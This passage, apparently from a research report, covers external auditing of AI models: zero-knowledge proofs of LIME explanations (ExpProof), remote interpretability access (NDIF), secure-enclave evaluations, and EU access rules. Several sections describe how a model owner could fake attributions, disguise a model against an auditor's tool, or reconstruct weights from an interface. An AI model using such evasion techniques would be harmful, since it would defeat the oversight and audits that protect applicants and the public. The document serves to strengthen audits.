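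A coarse map discloses much less than a gradient. For VGG-16, a Grad-CAM map has 196 numbers, while the gradient at the input has 150,528. In a linear model, however, attributions can reveal the weights. If an applicant's income is 3 units above the baseline and has an attribution of 0.6, the weight on income is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. A lender could limit this leak by naming the most important features without giving numbers.

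The customer also cannot tell whether the explanation is genuine, which is the larger problem. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank has an incentive to give rejected applicants an explanation they cannot contest, since a true one might prove discrimination in court. The bank could explain a different model from the one that made the decision, choose the tool's settings to hide a feature, or not run the tool at all.

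A customer can partly check attributions from Integrated Gradients with two queries, because the attributions must add up to the change in score. But for the three-input model, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b), a dishonest owner could return (0, 0, 1) instead of (2/3, 1/3, 0) and still pass. One more query, with c set to 0, would expose this because the score would not change. Swapping the credit for a and b would be harder to detect, since switching either input fully on or off has the same effect on the score. Yadav and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect individual customers to collect enough outputs and explanations for thorough checks.

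### Proving that an explanation is genuine

ExpProof uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the bank proves that it computed a LIME explanation correctly from a fixed model:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short string that does not reveal the weights but prevents the bank from substituting others later.
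2. The applicant sends a record and a random number. The bank adds its own random number, to which it has also committed, and the sum determines which altered records LIME will use. Neither side can therefore pick convenient ones.
3. The bank queries its model with these records, fits LIME's weighted sum, and returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

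Proving every step of the fitting procedure would be slow, so the bank proves only that the result is good enough. It supplies extra numbers from which the software can calculate a lower limit on the error of any fit. The error here includes LIME's penalty for large weights. If the error of the bank's fit is within a small margin of that limit, it is also within that margin of the lowest possible error.

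Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public collections of financial and census records with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand weights in total. Each explanation used 300 altered records. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a large server. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. The researchers had to round the weights to four decimal places for the proof software, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

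These times would be acceptable for a loan decision, but they are a poor basis for estimating how long a proof would take for a photo classifier with tens of millions of weights. A proof for Integrated Gradients would also have to cover the backward passes, whereas LIME needs only the model's outputs. And the researchers trained the test models themselves, so the experiment does not show how the system would work on a bank's real model.

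The architecture is public, but the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction and explanation already reveal. However, a bank could commit to a model trained to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, and its proofs would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this would require the bank to also prove how it trained the model.

### Running an outsider's code on the owner's servers

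A researcher who wants to try several tools or change activations needs more than finished maps. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this work remotely. The researcher writes code that refers to a model's layers, and the NNsight software converts it into a set of operations. A server of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which already has the model loaded, inserts these operations into the model's computation and returns the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, changing three activations in Llama-3.1-8B made it complete "The truth is the" with "lie".

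The code can include backward passes, so it could run Integrated Gradients with 50 points on the server and return only the attributions, not the 50 gradients. But NDIF currently hosts models whose weights are already public, and it mainly spares researchers the cost of running them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but they argue that companies could adopt the same design. Anthropic has built a comparable system, Garçon, for its own researchers.

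Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors indirectly run any process on a model but not copy its parameters. In their classification, such auditors can use all the techniques that require gradients, activations or further training.

An interface can reveal a model's weights even if they stay on the server. Casper and colleagues warn that it might let users reconstruct the weights if it returned each one multiplied by the activation it acts on. In the three-input model, input a contributes −0.4 to the internal sum when its value is 0.2, so anyone who sees both numbers can work out that the weight is −2. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses products of this kind at every layer, so an owner might agree to return the method's finished map but not its intermediate results. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when an owner objects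 to a particular request.

Under another proposal, the flexible query interface, auditors develop their code on a mock model, and the owner reads and approves the code before it runs on the real one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, object that arrangements like this protect the owner's secrets but not the auditor's. An owner who knows which explanation tool an auditor will use can disguise the model against that tool.

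### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can protect both the model's owner and the auditor. It is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside. The owner and the auditor check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before sending in the weights and the test inputs. The enclave then runs that software and releases the agreed results.

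Either side can hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave then restricts the hidden parts to a list of approved functions, none of which can send data out.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial involving Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial used the old GPT-2 model and a set of biology questions, both already public, and the evaluation ran in under two hours. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions.

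*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google put its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, and the auditing institute AVERI supplied unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

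The evaluators received outputs and results, but no gradients or activations. The same enclave could in principle run Integrated Gradients and release only the attributions. But encryption would not limit what an auditor could learn from the released numbers. If the approved code returned raw gradients, the auditor could use them to copy a simple model, just as they could with an ordinary interface. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes combining an enclave with a standard interface for internal signals and controls on everything that leaves it.

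The Gemini test also required considerable trust in Google. An enclave's guarantees normally depend on the cloud company and the chip maker not conspiring against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Google's services verified the signed fingerprint, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating software to check it. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so the auditors could not inspect it. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted the arrangement.

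Trask and colleagues report that the extra computation was less than 5% and that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. But they ran the test on a single graphics processor, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many machines.

### Inspection on the owner's premises

Casper and colleagues also suggest secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors could use the model's weights, layers and gradients freely but not take them away. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

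Inspectors would still leave with what they had learned. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who evaluates models for several companies could unintentionally pass on knowledge. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

Reports differ on whether evaluators already get this much access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. In November, Trask and colleagues wrote that many evaluators receive weights for work such as examining activations. They add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the model's owner, including its employees, which may explain the difference.

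### What the rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues explain that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but that the Code does not specify what each involves. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
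|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's written reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and further training on the evaluator's data | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also full access to activations and gradients | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

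Integrated Gradients would need AL3. On this reading of the Code, a company could offer state-of-the-art access without giving evaluators any gradients. Charnock and colleagues accept that others may interpret the Code differently. Their levels are also meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and would not give a rejected loan applicant any right to access.

Lack of time can constrain evaluators as much as lack of access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

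Other rules are similarly general. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics being evaluated, according to Charnock and colleagues. Someone checking which inputs a model relies on could argue, though not conclusively, that this includes gradients. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It does not mention gradients, though the wording is broad enough to cover them. The power belongs to the Commission, so customers and independent researchers cannot use it.

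Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff. They define four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the top two levels, which are not yet feasible, auditors would rely much less on what the company tells them.

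### Developers' objections

Developers favour narrower access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes practices among the group's member companies. The report recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data. It also warns that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power.

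The security objection is strongest for gradients and activations, since both can help someone reconstruct a model. Charnock and colleagues reply that owners can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts, log what they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors already work under similar restrictions. These measures make theft harder to commit and easier to trace, but an owner still has to decide which data an evaluator may take away.

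Safeguards also take up the time of staff who may have little experience with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. The Gemini test supports the objection, since people's time was the main bottleneck even though the evaluators asked only for outputs. But much of that time went into agreements and code review, some of which later evaluations could reuse.

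Confidentiality can also affect what the public learns. OpenAI says it supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can protect real secrets, but it also gives the company a say in how assessors describe its model's faults.
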